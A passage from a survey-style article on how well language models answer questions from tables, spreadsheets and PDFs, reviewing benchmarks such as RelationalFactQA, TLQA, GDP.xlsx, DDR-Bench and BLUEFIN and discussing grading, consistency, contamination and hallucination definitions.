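| gpt-oss-120b | 94.3% | 96.5% | 97.5% |

Almost none of the statements mentioned anything that was not in the table. Llama 3.1 8B's statements never did, so a check that only looked for invented names and values would have passed them all, but human checkers found more than 40% of them false.

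The programs made errors too. In 172 of their 211 disagreements with people, they rejected a statement that people had judged true. Some programs treated "most" as "all", and others reported no violations but still returned "false". The published figures imply that a "true" verdict was wrong about 2% of the time and a "false" verdict about 28% of the time. A user could therefore accept the statements that pass and have a person check the rest.

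Each model wrote its own checker, which put the weaker models at a double disadvantage. The comparison would be fairer if the strongest model wrote all the checkers. The tables also had only 15 rows each, and each model lost between 5 and 22 of the 100 tables because a step failed.

### Do larger models make more errors?

Mahapatra, Roy and Garain chose a title that is easy to misread, *Factual Inconsistency in Data-to-Text Generation Scales Exponentially with LLM Size* (2025). It sounds like a warning that errors multiply as models grow, but in most of their experiments errors became less frequent. "Exponentially" describes the shape of the curve:

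inconsistency = C × e^(βx) + D

Here x is the model's size and D is the level at which inconsistency settles. Where the curve fitted well, β was between −1.8 and −0.6, so the first term shrinks as x grows. If x is in billions of parameters, a β of −0.6 means this term halves every 1.2 billion parameters and is down to 9% at 4 billion. That agrees with the paper's finding that the improvement levels off at about 3 to 4 billion.

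Mahapatra and colleagues found the opposite trend on two narrow datasets, about restaurants and video games, when the models generated text with search methods that favour the most likely wording rather than by sampling. They suspect that the larger models had fit the training examples too closely.

Neither result is a good guide to current models. The researchers used Pythia, OPT and BLOOM, three families of early open models with at most 13 billion parameters, and trained them separately on each dataset. They measured errors only with automatic metrics. Newer evidence favours larger models, since the bigger version wrote more true statements in both families that Eida and colleagues tested, but the three Llama 2 models in RAGTruth show no steady trend with size.

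### Whole tables from memory

A person can also ask for a table without supplying any data, such as a list of US counties with their states and areas. *RelationalFactQA* (Satriani, Veltri and colleagues, 2025) contains 696 such questions, whose answers average 27 rows and 5 columns. Nine models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-4.1, had to write the tables from memory, and the researchers kept asking each model for more rows until it returned none.

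A program compares the result with a reference table. It ignores capital letters and accents, treats "1K" as 1,000, and accepts text within an edit distance of 10% of the expected length and numbers within 10% of the right value. It then calculates two scores. The cell score is an F1 that counts a value as right wherever it appears in the table. The row score is the share of reference rows that the model reproduced in full. Suppose a model swaps the lengths of Alder and Birch, giving 610 m for Alder and 420 m for Birch. The cell score is still perfect because every value is in the reference table, but both rows count as wrong in the row score.

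| Model | Cell score | Row score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 65.4% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 61.3% | 22.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.9% | 14.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 44.0% | 7.6% |

The paper's main finding, that no model exceeded 25% accuracy, refers to the row score, which is a strict measure. A model with a 75% chance of getting each cell right, independently of the others, would get every cell right in only about 24% of five-cell rows. The cell scores show that the models produced considerably more correct information than the row scores suggest, though their answers were still wrong or incomplete much of the time.

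The matching rules can misjudge answers. Satriani and colleagues describe a model that listed the area of Maricopa County as 8,500 square miles. When asked about that county alone, it correctly answered 9,224. But 8,500 is within 10% of 9,224, so the program would have accepted it. The researchers also reduced dates to years, and if the same tolerance applies to these, the program would accept 1800 in place of 1990. It would also reject "Bill J. Clinton" as a match for "Bill Clinton", because the names differ by three characters, which is more than the 10% limit allows.

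The Maricopa example nevertheless illustrates that a model can know a fact and still get it wrong in a table. The best evidence for this comes from an experiment that varied the number of columns. When the researchers asked for only one attribute, such as the state, accuracy was perfect. As they added more columns, up to fifty, accuracy on the original attribute fell steadily to 0.2, regardless of its position in the table. The facts in that column stayed the same, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the decline.

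In the main test, the row score also fell as tables became wider and longer. This drop is less informative because each extra column adds another chance to get a row wrong, and longer tables may include more obscure entries.

Selecting the right rows was harder than listing all of them. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.85 across the two scores on the ten questions that set no condition, but between 0.39 and 0.47 on those that did. In a two-step method, the model recalled a broader table, then ordinary software applied the conditions to it. This method raised the cell scores of all nine models, but GPT-4.1's row score fell to 17.4%.

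### Missing items and wrong dates

A list with dates can omit an item or give an item the wrong dates. *Evaluating List Construction and Temporal Understanding capabilities of Large Language Models* (Dumitru and colleagues, 2025) scores these failures separately. Its benchmark, TLQA, has 1,655 questions that ask for all the teams an athlete played for or all the political positions a person held, along with the years. The answers come from Wikipedia infoboxes and average 8.6 items.

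Precision and recall cover the items. For each item that matches, two further scores compare the years:

temporal overlap = years in both periods / years in the correct period

temporal Jaccard = years in both periods / years in either period

The town clerk Dunn served from 1955 to 1970, a span of 16 calendar years. If a model answers "1955–1975", the overlap is 16/16 = 1, because the answer includes every correct year. The Jaccard score is 16/21 = 0.76, because the five extra years count against it. An item missing from the list lowers recall but not the date scores.

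*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) also separates omissions from errors by counting an answer as partly right only if it contains some of the correct items and no incorrect ones.

TLQA is especially useful because it compares answers to the same questions with and without data. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini. In the middle column, a search program supplied three fact boxes, which may not have included the right one.

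| Score | From memory | With search results | With the right fact box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 62.0% | 73.5% | 93.7% |
| Recall | 48.7% | 66.6% | 95.0% |
| Temporal overlap | 61.0% | 75.1% | 96.0% |
| Temporal Jaccard | 55.0% | 72.9% | 94.9% |

When answering from memory, the model left out about half of the items and often gave wrong dates for those it named. Dumitru and colleagues suggest that models tend to omit little-known organizations. That can't be the whole explanation, because in one of their examples a model listed two positions held by the Swedish politician Ulf Kristersson but left out prime minister.

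Giving the model the right fact box nearly eliminated both kinds of error, but the answer key comes from the same box, so the task was close to copying. The model still had trouble when it had to select items from the box. On questions limited to certain years, it missed 20% of the correct items. On questions about what came before or after another position or team, it found 94% of the correct items, but 17% of the items it named did not belong.

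Some of the remaining date errors are debatable. One question asks which teams David Beckham played for between 2000 and 2010. The answer key lists LA Galaxy as 2007–2010, because the question's period ends in 2010, and a model lost points for answering 2007–2012, the years Beckham actually spent at the club. Cutting dates off this way may explain why, on the questions limited to certain years, GPT-4o-mini with the right fact box scored 96% on overlap but only 85% on Jaccard.

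Supplying the data mainly helps with facts that a model doesn't know or can't recall reliably, and does much less to prevent errors of interpretation. The models in RAGTruth had the record in the prompt when they treated blank fields as "no", and the FreshTab models had the list of *Bird*'s awards when they ranked it above films not in the table.

The benefit also depends on leaving out irrelevant material. When Dumitru and colleagues added one irrelevant fact box alongside the right one, Mistral 7B's scores dropped noticeably, and boxes that resembled the right one lowered scores more than random ones did. Completeness is therefore probably harder to achieve in a professional workbook, where many sheets look alike.

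## Professional workbooks handled with tools

At work, people usually give a model a whole workbook rather than one clean table, including outdated tabs, cell comments and pasted diagrams, and ask a question that assumes some knowledge of the business. But a current model can open the file, run code on it and look again instead of reading it all at once, which should make very large tables much easier to handle.

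*GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) measured how much difficulty remains. Its benchmark has 70 requests, each with its own file, from professionals in 13 fields, including construction, healthcare and insurance. The 58 Excel workbooks and 12 CSV files (plain tables of comma-separated values) contain 2.18 million filled cells in total. A few very large files hold most of these cells, while the median file has only about 3,600, which a program can read almost instantly.

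The requests are short, and 58 of the 70 don't contain the word "tab" or "sheet". One is for the location and number of the cabinet that holds the DC auxiliary power supply, and the only other detail given is that the number should start with +MDY. The workbook has about 16,000 filled cells, but the right number appears only in a diagram pasted onto a worksheet. In other files, records that need different treatment are struck through, or a summary total omits a row. In 14 tasks, the request contains a wrong figure or can't be answered from the file, and the model has to point this out.

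Each model made five attempts at each task, with up to an hour per attempt and no internet access. It could use Python, the spreadsheet program LibreOffice and software that reads text in images. The instructions contained no advice about spreadsheets.

### Complete lists with nothing extra

Each task has about 11 yes-or-no criteria for the answer, for a total of 791 across all tasks. A model judge, which can open the file, checks the final answer against every criterion. An attempt passes only if it meets all of them.

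| Kind of criterion | Number | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 357 | A particular fact or value |
| Completeness | 97 | Every item that belongs in the answer |
| Exclusivity | 72 | No item that does not belong |
| Conditional | 124 | Correct details for any item the answer includes |
| Prohibition | 140 | Avoiding a particular mistake |
| Permissive | 1 | Nothing (it allows an optional remark) |

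In 39 of the 70 tasks, the answer must meet both a completeness criterion, which requires 100% recall, and an exclusivity criterion, which requires 100% precision.

One of these tasks concerns a workbook of rented properties. The request includes a table of all tenancies with a discount about to end or a break clause (which lets a party end the lease early) that can still be used. Nine tenancies qualify. The model Muse Spark 1.3 correctly listed the six with expiring discounts but left out the three that qualify only through a tenant's break clause. The attempt failed in GDP.xlsx. Its precision was 6/6 and its recall 6/9, for an F1 of 0.80, the same as the earlier answer "Alder and Birch".

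In another task, a medical researcher wants the codes that a set of forms uses for patients who are housebound or have arthritis. GPT-6 Astra gave three of the eight housebound codes, each with the right value, for an F1 of 0.55. It also didn't mention that the first form has no field for arthritis. The answer met four of the seven criteria and failed.

The all-or-nothing rule is harsh, but averaging over criteria would give credit to blank answers. A blank answer automatically satisfies nearly all the conditional criteria and prohibitions, so it would meet about a third of the 791 criteria. Under the all-or-nothing rule it can't pass any task, because every task has at least one affirmative or completeness criterion.

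Strict scoring also suits the table's purpose. If a landlord relies on a table of tenancies that omits three tenants, those tenants could leave without warning, and the six correct rows don't make up for that.

### The scores

Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best of 20 model configurations, passing 38.3% of its attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 30.3% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 29.1%. No other configuration exceeded 25%, and the median was 19.3%. These figures are fairly imprecise because there were only 70 tasks, and the standard error for the top score is up to 5.8 percentage points.

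The scores date from September 30, 2026, and newer models have come out since. On November 18, Surge AI, which built the benchmark, announced that Google's Gemini 4 Neon had taken the lead, so its score is presumably above 38.3%. Google's models have improved quickly, as Argon already scored 28 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The researchers exclude from the average any attempt that runs past one hour, instead of counting it as a failure. This may slightly favour slow models. If a model times out mostly on hard tasks, its average omits some attempts it would probably have failed.

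### Four failed attempts

Garre and colleagues examined four failures in detail, including the two incomplete lists.

| Task | Model | Error | Where the missed evidence was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent forecast | Muse Spark 1.3 | Listed 6 of 9 tenancies | On a tab of break clauses |
| Medical forms | GPT-6 Astra | Listed 3 of 8 codes and did not mention the missing field | In the same data dictionary |
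| Equipment register | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Named the wrong cabinet | In a diagram pasted onto a worksheet |
| Product certification | GPT-6 Astra | Recommended two products when only one was ready | On another tab |

All four answers missed something in the file. The first two are strictly omissions, because everything they listed was correct. In the other two, missing the evidence led to a false answer. The cabinet Gemini named does exist, and another sheet connects it with auxiliary power signals, so a user who looked it up might well believe the answer.

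The certification error is the most serious. A product with a pending certification was acceptable only if a particular party was handling it. GPT-6 Astra wrote that the workbook did not identify who was handling it, but one tab did. This is a hallucination, because the file contradicts the claim. It also resembles the mistake small models made on ClaimDB when they reported a lack of evidence even though the evidence was there. A false claim that information is missing can do more harm than an ordinary gap in a list, because a user who believes it has no reason to keep looking.

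The models had the tools to find nearly everything. As Garre and colleagues point out, a few lines of Python can list every tab, comment, filter and embedded image in a workbook, and a model that accepts images can then view the pictures. In the rent workbook, a filter hides one of the missing tenancies from a person viewing the sheet, but a program that reads the cells directly would normally still find it. However, the common way to load a workbook into Python, as plain tables, keeps the values but drops the formatting, comments and drawings, so a model that starts this way can miss the diagram even if it searches thoroughly.

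Four failures can't show how common each kind of error is. The researchers chose three to cover the public tasks and one from the rest, and they describe only the final answers, not the steps that led to them. For example, a model might never have opened the tab of break clauses, or it might have read the tab and then left out the second condition.

### How representative are the tasks?

The professionals who wrote the tasks each started from a piece of work that leading AI models had failed to do for them. The tasks are therefore difficult, and a model that passes 38% of them would probably pass many more of the questions an office worker asks in a normal week.

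*GDP.pdf* (Garre, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier Surge AI benchmark with even stricter selection. It has 100 questions about professional PDF documents, such as leases and benefits packets, and Surge AI included a question only if at least two leading models made a serious error on it. The models received the PDF but no tools. In July 2026 the best of 17 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 30.7%. The researchers warn that such figures don't describe professional document work in general.

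A comparison with a third test shows how much the choice of tasks matters. Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026) measures how well language models build financial models in Excel. The table gives the scores of the three models that led GDP.xlsx at its launch. The GDP.pdf scores come from a later leaderboard by Surge AI.

| Model | GDP.xlsx | GDP.pdf | Excel Modeling Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
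| Gemini 4 Argon | 38.3% | 28.4% | 75.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 30.3% | 30.6% | 75.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 29.1% | 31.4% | 75.7% |

The same models score about twice as high or more on the Excel test, so the difference must come from the tasks and the scoring. A GDP.xlsx score of 30% therefore can't mean that a model is generally poor with spreadsheets.

The pass rates also leave out partial success. If every criterion were equally hard and independent of the others, a model would need to meet about 92% of them to pass 38% of tasks with 11 criteria each. Failures probably cluster in the harder tasks, so the real share of criteria met is likely to be lower, but it could still be far above 38%. By the same arithmetic, if the judge wrongly rejected 1% of the criteria that a good answer meets, about one good answer in ten would fail. Garre and colleagues don't report how often the judge agrees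 with people.

Outsiders can't easily check this, because only three of the 70 tasks are public. Keeping the other 67 private is a sensible protection against contamination, but it also prevents anyone else from looking for errors in the criteria. Researchers have found such errors in most of the datasets they have rechecked.

Finally, Surge AI has a commercial interest in the results because it sells data and evaluation services to AI developers. It has collected human feedback for Anthropic, built a set of maths problems for OpenAI and evaluated a model for Microsoft. A benchmark on which every model does badly is good advertising for these services. But Artificial Analysis, which doesn't belong to Surge AI, has also found that models often fail on such work. In its *Announcing AA-AnalystAgent* (2026), which covers 80 questions about real spreadsheets and documents, the best model solved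 54% of the questions on all five attempts. Requiring success on every attempt is stricter than averaging over attempts, so this figure isn't directly comparable with 38.3%.

### Exploring a database without a question

GDP.xlsx suggests that models with tools leave things out, but it doesn't measure how often they make things up. DDR-Bench, a benchmark from *Hunt Instead of Wait* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to measuring this. It gives a model a database and the name of something to investigate, such as a patient or a company, but no question. The model can run database queries and Python code with no set limit. It writes a short finding after each step and a full report at the end.

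The benchmark covers 100 hospital patients, 100 American companies and 91 people who wore activity trackers. The hospital and company databases originally contained both numbers and text, such as doctors' notes and the written parts of annual reports. The researchers removed the text, had GPT-5 mini extract facts from it, and kept those that experts considered possible to infer from the remaining data. For the people with trackers, the facts come from surveys about their mental and social well-being. The full checklist has 2,058 facts, and a model's score is the share that its findings support.

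Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, averaging 47.7%, while GPT-5.2 reached 37.1%. Both models are now old, but their results are useful because the researchers also looked for the causes of failure. They examined 206 facts that models had missed and attributed 58% of the failures to insufficient exploration, meaning that the model either never looked at the right table or found the relevant data and didn't pursue it. Other failures came from misreading the results, such as describing a falling trend as a rising one.

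Models also lost facts they had already found. For companies, the findings Claude wrote along the way supported 77% of the checklist, but its final reports supported only 61%. DeepSeek-V3.2 dropped from 61% to 38%. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because a report is shorter than the notes behind it. A model that has to produce a complete list could lose fewer items by saving each one to a file as it goes.

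Strictly speaking, though, a missing fact isn't an omission here, because the model was never asked for it. When the researchers turned each checklist fact into an explicit question, the score of one open model, Qwen3-Next, rose from 46% to 71% on the company data. It could evidently find many of the facts but either hadn't looked for them or had left them out. On the hospital data it still found only 27%, so an explicit question is often not enough.

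### Few hallucinations and many gaps

Liu and colleagues also checked 1,850 findings for hallucinations, which they conclude are very rare. They write that most models had a rate of zero and the rest stayed below 5%, but none of the ten models in their table has an average of zero, and the averages range from 0.6% for Gemini 3 Flash to 5.7% for Qwen3-Next. Of the 30 separate results (ten models on three databases), 12 are zero.

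Even a measured hallucination rate of zero is only weak evidence that the true rate is very low. If the checked findings were spread evenly across the results, each result would be based on about 60 findings. A model that hallucinates in 4% of its findings would show no hallucinations in a sample of that size about one time in twelve.

The definition of a hallucination matters more here than the sample size. Liu and colleagues counted a finding as a hallucination only if it contained a true fact that the model couldn't have inferred from what it had seen. This is a good way to check whether models were using memorized facts to score well, which is what they wanted to know, but it leaves out false claims, which are what most people worry about. If a model describes a falling trend as a rising one, the error lowers its checklist score without adding to its hallucination rate. GPT-6 Astra's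 false claim about the certification wouldn't count as a hallucination either.

The low hallucination rates in DDR-Bench are therefore compatible with the high failure rates in GDP.xlsx. DDR-Bench's hallucination rate measures how much of what the model wrote came from outside the data, while GDP.xlsx measures how often everything the answer should contain is there and correct. The list of six tenancies would have a hallucination rate of zero by DDR-Bench's method but fail by GDP.xlsx's. A list of only one tenancy would also have a rate of zero, although it would be much less useful.

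The two kinds of error can also be connected, when an incomplete search leads a model to make a plausible guess. In the hospital database, some models limited the number of rows their queries returned, so they saw only part of a patient's medication list. They then added other drugs that doctors often prescribe for the same condition. Liu and colleagues note that this did not affect the scores but could be dangerous in healthcare.

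### Changing a number and recalculating

Most answers in these benchmarks are in the file or follow from its current contents. Financial analysts also ask what would happen if a number in the file changed. *BLUEFIN* (Kundurthy, Na et al., 2026) tests this with 36 private questions about financial workbooks, many of which require the model to change inputs, recalculate the workbook and read off a result.

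In one example, a lender advances money against a company's oil inventory. The task is to find the maximum advance in week 20 if prices rose by 10%, the advance rate fell by 10 percentage points, and two periods in the repayment schedule were halved. The row for week 20 shows inventory worth $147 million and a rate of 85%. Using only that row gives 147 × 1.1 × 0.75 = $121.3 million. The correct answer is $113 million, presumably because the shorter periods affect the result through formulas elsewhere in the workbook. The first answer uses real figures and correct arithmetic, so the error would be hard to spot without recalculating the workbook.

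| Model | Questions about workbooks | Edits to workbooks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.0% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 44.4% | 49.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4% | 46.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.3% | 43.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 34.7% | 27.8% |

These models are from spring 2026. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 amounts to only two of the 36 questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 44% here but only about 10% on GDP.xlsx, a difference that again reflects the tests more than the model.

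The second column comes from 75 tasks in which the model had to extend or change a workbook. The scoring gives credit for each criterion met, weighted by importance. The best score was still below 50%, so strict grading is not the only reason models score low on professional workbooks.

Depending on the model, the edits met 49% to 68% of the criteria about formulas, but only 20% to 48% of those about the resulting numbers. When the judge changed an input and recalculated, 15% to 37% of the results were right. A formula that looks correct can still fail this test if, for example, it depends on a figure that the model typed in as a fixed number.

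Recalculating the workbook before finishing would reveal some of these errors. GPT-5.5 did so on every task and Claude Opus 4.7 on 75% of them, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.20 did so on fewer than half. These two also had the lowest scores when an input changed. Five models are too few to prove that recalculating improved the scores, since the stronger models may have written better formulas. On about 8% of the editing tasks, Sonnet looked through the workbook and returned it unchanged.

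### Misread cells in PDFs

In GDP.pdf, where the models had no tools, the most common mistake was instead reading the wrong cell, row or column, especially in tables with merged cells or stacked headers. A model that can load a table into a program avoids many of these mistakes, because the program keeps each value in its column. But the two benchmarks also use different files and questions, so comparing them can't show how much of the difference in errors is due to the tools.

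One PDF contains a long table of companies that offer paid bereavement leave, and the question asks for the first five by date. A footnote changes Mastercard's date, which moves it out of the first five. Most models ignored the footnote and produced a neat but wrong timeline. Sorting by the dates in the table, with or without a program, gives the same wrong answer unless the model reads the footnote.

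Scores on GDP.pdf have risen slowly. GPT-6.1 Sol has the best result on Surge AI's later leaderboard, at 35%. Gemini 4 Neon came first in a separate run, Artificial Analysis' *GDP.pdf Benchmark*, with 33.4%.

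## How far the scores can be trusted

A model that always passes the same 38 of 100 spreadsheet tasks gets the same average score as one that passes every task 38% of the time. A user could give the consistent model those 38 tasks with some confidence, but would have to check all of the other model's work. The pass rates in GDP.xlsx are averages over five attempts at each task, so they don't show which kind of model a score describes. An average can also mislead if the model saw the data or the questions in training, or if the grader or the answer key is wrong.

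### Right once or right every time

Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, released in November 2026, measures consistency directly. It has 544 easy prompts in 136 families of four closely related questions (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026, *Humanity's First Exam*). Of these prompts, 316 have images and 228 are text only (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). It is a general test and mostly not about tables. In one prompt, the model is given a picture of coffee mugs and must count those in front that have no steam rising from them.

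The top five of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on single attempts. The test's main measure, family pass⁴, is much stricter. A model passes a family of four prompts only if it answers every prompt correctly on all four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure, with scores ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

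To pass a family, a model must get all 16 answers right. If it is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will pass 0.97¹⁶ = 61% of families. The published average is much higher, so the models' errors must be concentrated in a small number of prompts. If a model always fails the same 3% of prompts, repeating a prompt adds no new failures. With four prompts per family and the failing prompts scattered at random, it will pass 0.97⁴ = 88.5% of families, which is close to the published average. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on single attempts. It would pass 70% of families if its errors were independent and 91% if it always failed the same scattered prompts. It actually passed 92.4%, which suggests that its errors also cluster within families.

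The researchers chose prompts that expose failures, including a family only if at least one of five models from spring 2026 got its original question wrong at least once in four attempts. Everyday questions would probably give higher scores. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt at these prompts, below the leading models' scores.

Visual perception errors made up 73% of the wrong answers. According to Rojas, 31% of the wrong answers came from misjudging a position, direction or path, and 23% from miscounting objects. These figures fit the poor results on photographs of tables, but they are weak evidence of how well a model counts the rows of a table supplied as text.

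*FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial auditing, is closer to professional work with structured data. Each model attempted every task eight times.

| Model | Passed on a single run | Passed on all of four runs | Passed on all of eight runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 50% | 44% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66% | 44% | 31% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 23% | 18% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 18% | 13% |
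| Kimi K3 | 29% | 7% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28% | 19% | 18% |

Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash look equally good on a single run, but Gemini passed 18% of the tasks on every run, while there was no task that Kimi passed on every run. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 87% of the tasks at least once and 44% every time, so it passed the other 43% on some runs and failed them on others.

Better models seem to gain consistency faster than new abilities. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tested this by having models diagnose faults in computer systems, with three runs per case. Replacing the weaker model Luna with the stronger Sol raised the share of cases solved at least once by only 2 to 7 percentage points, but cut the share solved on some runs but not all from 32–36% to 7–8%.

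Luna's inconsistency also made it hard to compare methods. With the coding agent Codex, it solved 62%, 69% and 76% of the cases on its three runs. With an agent that queries a database, it solved between 66% and 71%. A researcher who ran each agent once could have concluded that either was better.

Averages over a large test are steadier than individual answers, so a model may score about the same in each run while failing different questions. *Beyond Isolated Dots* (2025) tested five models on constructing tables, running each model five times. The standard deviation of a model's cell F1 within a single subject area was mostly below 3 percentage points. The paper cites this as confirmation that the differences between models are meaningful. But the top three models averaged 43% to 44% and the bottom two 41%, and the order within each group changed from run to run. The largest standard deviation,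 7.6 points, came from Kimi K2.5, which occasionally produced a file that the scoring program could not read.

The number of runs needed depends on the purpose. A model that fails half the time will still succeed four times in a row about one time in sixteen, so four clean runs of an important task prove little. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) repeats each data-science prompt about 100 times. A model that fails 3% of the time would get through 100 runs without an error only about 5% of the time. Repeating a whole benchmark this often takes a lot of computing, but it is practical for a report that a company produces every week.

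### Has the model seen the table before?

Repeated runs can't reveal contamination, since a memorized answer may be right every time. One way to detect it is to ask a model to reproduce a table's rows, but a model can have learned a table fairly well without being able to recite it. Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, use easier multiple-choice questions instead.

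Their method has two kinds of question, each with five options. In a completion question, the model sees a row with some cells hidden and picks the missing values. For the bridge record, it might see "Birch, Norwick, opened ?, 610 m" and five possible years. In an existence question, it sees five complete rows and picks the real one. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The researchers prefer rows with unusual combinations of values, which are harder to guess, and call a model contaminated if it does significantly better than chance.

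The researchers applied this method to eight well-known public datasets. In the published results, it found contamination in all six models for the table of Titanic passengers and a census table of incomes, in five models for a table of credit card customers, and in four for Fisher's iris measurements. It found none for the other four datasets, or for an artificial table that the models couldn't have seen. On the census table, the older approach of asking for whole rows had found no memorization, with 0 correct out of 250 for every model tested.

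A more sensitive test is also easier to pass with ordinary knowledge. Someone who has never seen the Titanic data could guess that a first-class passenger paid a high fare. To separate such knowledge from memory, Silvestri and colleagues made altered versions of each table. When they resampled every column separately, which breaks the links within rows, the models still did fairly well on the Titanic data, so part of their advantage must have come from knowing which values are common. Accuracy dropped substantially when the researchers swapped the values or replaced names with codes. They interpret the drop as a sign of knowledge tied to the original dataset, but the same changes would also prevent the models from using common sense about ships and fares.

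The researchers grade the evidence, with beating random guessing as the weakest grade. On the Titanic data, the models also beat programs that used the frequencies of the values. "Not entirely unseen" would describe the weaker cases better than "contaminated".

A model may have memorized a table's values or a test's questions and answers, and the two need different checks. A model that has memorized a Wikipedia table could answer almost any question about it, even a new one, without reading the copy in the prompt. Counterfactual tables can expose this. A model that has memorized a benchmark's questions and answers may do well on those without improving on others, which researchers can detect by rewording the questions or writing new ones. Fresh tables, like those in StructFact-Unseen, prevent both problems until they end up in training data. Silvestri and colleagues tested only whether models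 knew the tables' values. They did not measure how much this knowledge raises a model's score, and they note that it may not raise the score at all if the prompt doesn't lead the model to recall the values.

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) tested whether models had memorized questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects but doesn't test tables. In one experiment, the researchers hid a wrong option, told the model which option was right, and asked it to supply the hidden one. GPT-4o reproduced the wrong option word for word in 15.6% of cases and Qwen3-235B in 21.4%. Knowledge of the subject can't explain most of these matches, although some wrong options are easy to guess, such as the missing one in a series of combinations.

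The rewording experiment is less convincing. GPT-4o rewrote 100 questions in two ways, and six older models answered all three versions. Average accuracy was 61.5% on the originals, 56.4% on plain paraphrases, and 54.5% on versions that described people and things indirectly instead of naming them. The average drop from the originals to the indirect versions was 7.0 points, but Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-235B each lost 14.6 points and GPT-4o lost none.

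The indirect versions are harder even for a model that has never seen the exam. "The town whose first bridge opened in 1931" requires one more step than "Norwick", so some of the drop would occur without any memorization. The figures also have problems. The paper's breakdown by subject gives an average drop of 11.5 points for what should be the same answers. DeepSeek-R1 scored 29.2% on the original questions, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. A strong model should score much higher, so something probably went wrong in collecting or reading its answers. A similar test for tables would need rewordings that add no steps, and a set of new questions reworded in the same way for comparison.

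### Unsupported or false?

Two graders can give the same answer different labels because they define hallucination differently. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, measured how much this changes the reported hallucination rate. They had three small open models answer 300 general-knowledge questions, each with one or more short reference answers.

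Suppose a model is asked which of the four bridges is the oldest, and the reference answer is "Alder". The model replies, "Alder, which opened in 1931". The year is correct but isn't in the reference answer. A grader who flags every claim that the reference doesn't support will call the year a hallucination, while one who flags only claims that contradict the reference or are specific and untrue will accept it.

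People labeled all 900 answers under the narrower definition. Model judges then labeled the same answers under each definition. The table shows the hallucination rates that two of the judges found, based on the published error counts.

| Grader and definition | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, false claims only | 44.7% | 38.0% | 51.0% |
| GPT-5.4, anything unsupported | 81.0% | 79.3% | 99.0% |
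| GPT-5.4, false claims only | 47.0% | 37.7% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, anything unsupported | 48.3% | 44.7% | 54.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, false claims only | 44.3% | 35.7% | 52.3% |

Under the broader definition, GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of the 147 Mistral answers that people considered correct. Extra details seem to be the main reason. When the researchers removed such details from a set of answers in a separate check, the share of correct answers wrongly flagged fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. Claude Opus 4.7 evidently applied the same instruction much more leniently, so even a capable judge model needs a precise instruction.

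Valjakka and colleagues limit their criticism to general-knowledge tests. When a user supplies a table and wants answers based only on it, it makes sense to flag unsupported claims, such as the earlier one that Cedar is a steel arch. But the judge must compare the answer with the whole table. The year 1931 is in the bridge table but not in the answer key, so a judge given only the key could flag a detail the model had read correctly.

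### Errors in keys and judges

The answer key can be wrong too. Park and colleagues' recheck of HybridQA suggested that a correct reply would be marked wrong on about one question in ten. If so, a perfect model would score about 90%, and a two-point gap between strong models might only reflect which one happened to match the key's errors. The estimate is rough, because 10 faulty questions in a sample of 100 are compatible with a true rate of about 5% to 17%. Park and colleagues were also introducing a competing dataset, so an independent audit would be useful, but there appears to be no large one for table questions.

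Automatic scoring adds its own errors. Strict matching can reject correct answers written in a different notation, as it seems to have done on Kim, Kang and Jung's tables. A loose tolerance like RelationalFactQA's accepts some wrong numbers.

Model judges handle differences in wording better, but there is little evidence on how well they grade table answers. In WildTableBench, the judge's grades matched human grades about 96% of the time. If the other 4% all favoured one model, they could change the order of Kimi K2.5, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, whose scores lie within 4.2 points of each other.

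Valjakka and colleagues' data show in more detail how judges go wrong, though not on tables. Even with the narrower definition, GPT-5.4 disagreed with the human labels on 123 of the 900 answers and Claude Opus 4.7 on 112, compared with 258 for ROUGE-L, a score based on word overlap. Some of the judges' disagreements may be due to human error, since two people who labeled the same answers also disagreed at times (Cohen's kappa was 0.81). The judges' overall rates were still fairly accurate because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. On the Gemma answers, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 16 and wrongly accepted 17.

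Researchers can correct a rate for the judge's errors if people label a sample of the answers. If *f* is the share of correct answers that the judge wrongly flags and *m* is the share of hallucinations it misses, then

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (1 − f − m)

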